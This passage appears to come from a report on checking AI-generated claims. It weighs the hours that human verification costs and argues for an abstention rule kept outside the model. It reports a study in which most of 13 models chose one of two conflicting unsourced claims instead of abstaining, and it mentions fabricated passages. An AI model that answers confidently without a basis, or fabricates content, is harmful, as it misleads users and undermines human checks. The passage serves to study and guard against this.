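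Checking many passages by hand takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, a person would need about 26 hours to check the 315 unresolved passages in the earlier example, or 53 minutes for each fabrication found. Cheng, Hu and colleagues plan to measure how much interruptions burden users for this reason. An operator would do better to reserve human checks for claims like D, where a mistake could hurt someone.

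The system also needs a rule outside the model for when to abstain. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" to the options for two conflicting claims without sources, the average probability of that option ranged from 0.2% to 59% across the 13 models. Most models chose one of the two claims, although they had no information that favoured either.
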